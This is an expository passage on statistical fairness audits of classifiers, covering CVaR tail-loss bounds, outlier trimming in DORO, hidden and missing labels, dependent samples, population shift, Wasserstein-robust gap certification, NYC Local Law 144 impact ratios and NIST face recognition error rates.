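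Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, measured how much outliers harm a classifier trained to minimise CVaR. On COMPAS, CVaR training was unstable and gave worse results than ordinary training. They then removed the 200 training cases that an ordinary model fitted worst and repeated this four more times, which left 4,049 of 5,049 cases. CVaR training was stable on the remaining cases. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR training again got much worse, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

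The DORO method helped by leaving out a small share of the largest losses at each training step. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group among four overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | DORO with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

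DORO beat plain CVaR on all three datasets, although the gain on COMPAS was less than a percentage point. DORO had an extra setting to tune, and Zhai and colleagues chose the settings by the worst group's accuracy, which requires the group labels that the method is meant to work without. On CelebA, ignoring 0.5% of the cases worked best, and ignoring too many lowered the worst group's accuracy.

Dropping the largest losses is much riskier in an audit than in training. If five of 500 people really have a loss of 1, removing the top 1% lowers the CVaR from 0.1 to 0 and hides everyone the classifier harmed. *DORO* and *Contextures* (2025) both treat cases with high losses as likely outliers, though *Contextures* acknowledges the objection that they may not be. To restore a guarantee after dropping 1% of the losses, the auditor would have to add back about 0.1, which cancels the benefit of dropping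 them.

An auditor can still use a trimmed average to decide which records to check. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) discusses interval CVaR, another name for the VaR interval. If the average loss between the 90th and 99th percentiles is far below the ordinary CVaR, the top 1% of losses accounts for most of the difference. In a sample of 500, the auditor can check those five people's records by hand.

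### Harm that the labels hide

Checking only the records with large losses finds label errors that make the classifier look worse than it is, but misses those that make it look better. Suppose 5% of a group's applicants deserve the top rank, but both the records and the classifier put them in the bottom rank, so their recorded losses are 0. With correct labels, each would have a loss of 0.925, and the CVaR for the worst tenth would be at least 0.46. Such missed errors are a serious concern with the Nursery data, whose labels come from a decision model that used family finances.

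Biased labels can make the gap between groups appear to shrink when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) used deliberately corrupted labels to study models that mark regions of an image, and scored them by how well the marked region overlapped the correct one. On CelebA, raising the level of label bias from 50% to 75% reduced the gap measured against the corrupted labels from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against the clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

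An auditor can look for hidden harm by having experts relabel a random sample of low-loss cases without seeing the old label or the prediction. If they find no mistakes in 200 cases, then with 95% confidence at most 1.5% of low-loss cases have a hidden error. At a tail share of 10%, those errors could still raise CVaR by up to 0.15. The experts also must not share the bias that affected the original labels.

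Labels are sometimes missing. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing accepted people can't detect a disparity among rejected ones. The bank could predict the missing outcomes with another model, but that model's errors can make existing biases worse.

The cautious alternative is to give every unlabelled person a loss of 1. If 4% of a group have no label, this can raise the CVaR for the worst tenth by up to 0.4. If 10% have no label, the CVaR is 1 and the audit is useless. A lender that rejects a third of its applicants would therefore need to rely on predicted outcomes or approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

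### When the population changes

All the distribution-free bounds assume that the sampled losses are independent draws from the population the auditor wants to describe. Suppose a sample of 500 applicants consists of 100 sets of five siblings, and siblings always have the same loss. The sample then contains no more information than 100 independent applicants would. If nobody has any loss, the exact limit is 0.30, but an auditor who treated all 500 as independent would report 0.06.

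Records collected over time can also depend on one another. Mulumudi and colleagues find that when this dependence fades exponentially, it reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to about $n/\ln n$, ignoring constant factors. With 500 records, the effective sample size would be about 80.

Next year's applicants may also differ from this year's. CVaR gives some protection if the same kinds of people apply in different proportions. Suppose no kind of applicant becomes more than $k$ times as common, and the classifier's losses on each kind stay the same. The new CVaR for the worst tenth is then no higher than the old CVaR for the worst $0.1/k$, because the new tail gives no one more than $10k$ times their old weight. An auditor who thinks some kinds of applicant might become twice as common should therefore use the bound for the worst 5%. For 500 people with no observed losses, this raises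 the exact limit from 0.06 to 0.12.

The auditor needs to allow separately for new kinds of applicant. If they make up 3% of next year's population and the auditor knows nothing about their losses, they can raise the CVaR for the worst tenth by as much as 0.3.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, allow for a different kind of change, in which people's features shift slightly. They measure the change by Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The auditor finds the largest gap between two groups' rates in any population within a chosen radius of the sample.

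In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most the radius. Suppose a bank approves 70% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B. If 4% of the qualified applicants in A are just below the cutoff and 5% of those in B are just above it, small movements could carry all of them across, changing the approval rates to 74% and 55% and widening the gap from 10 to 19 percentage points.

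Another version limits the total movement. The algorithm first moves the people who widen the gap most per unit of distance, and continues until it reaches that limit. Small groups are again at a disadvantage. If 1% of the whole population is close to the cutoff and the smaller of the two groups makes up 5% of it, Ehyaei and colleagues' simplest condition adds 20 points to the measured gap.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest gap found around the sample is at least the true gap in the population sampled. This covers sampling error but not a later shift. They recommend a larger radius to cover a shift, but the inequality they give in support limits how cautious the audit is, not how large the gap can become. The theorem also requires very large samples, because the smallest radius it permits shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Halving the radius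 therefore takes 16 times as many people.

They tested the audit on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. They repeatedly drew 1,000 cases, trained a classifier on them and computed the largest gap within a radius of 0.01 (an appendix says 0.001). This figure was usually above the gap in the full dataset, as intended, although they show the results only in charts. Because the samples and the full dataset came from the same population, the experiment tested sampling error and not a shift. In a separate experiment, they recomputed standard fairness measures for one fixed classifier on new samples of 1,000. The results varied widely on several datasets, so an auditor's findings may depend heavily on the sample.

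The method limits gaps in rates but doesn't limit CVaR, so it can't replace a bound on tail loss. It also doesn't allow for errors in the recorded labels or changes in the share of each label within a group.

### Rates and ratios in current audits

Snell and colleagues hoped that their bounds would help companies answer regulators' questions. Two prominent examples of public auditing use simpler measures. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

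The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio or require a bound on sampling error. Chance can therefore make a small group look better or worse off than it is. Suppose a tool selects 40% of a large group and has a 40% chance of selecting each member of a group of 25. It will usually select between about 20% and 60% of the small group. The small group's ratio is 0.5 if the tool selects 20% of it, but if the tool selects 60%, the small group has the highest rate and the large group's ratio falls to 0.67. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of this noise but also excludes the groups with the least data.

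These ratios don't depend on who was qualified. A tool could select 40% of each group, choosing the best candidates from one and picking at random from the other, and both ratios would be 1. To compute a tail loss, the auditor would need a true label for each applicant, including those the employer rejected.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does have true labels for its face recognition tests, because it knows which photographs show the same person. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms measured, for each group, how often an algorithm matched photographs of two different people and how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others.

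NIST's samples contained millions of photographs, so sampling error matters much less than in a group of 100. But a group's false match rate is an average over pairs of photographs, and it can be low even if the algorithm repeatedly confuses a few members of the group with other people. An auditor could detect this by computing each person's false match rate and averaging the highest tenth of those rates within each group.
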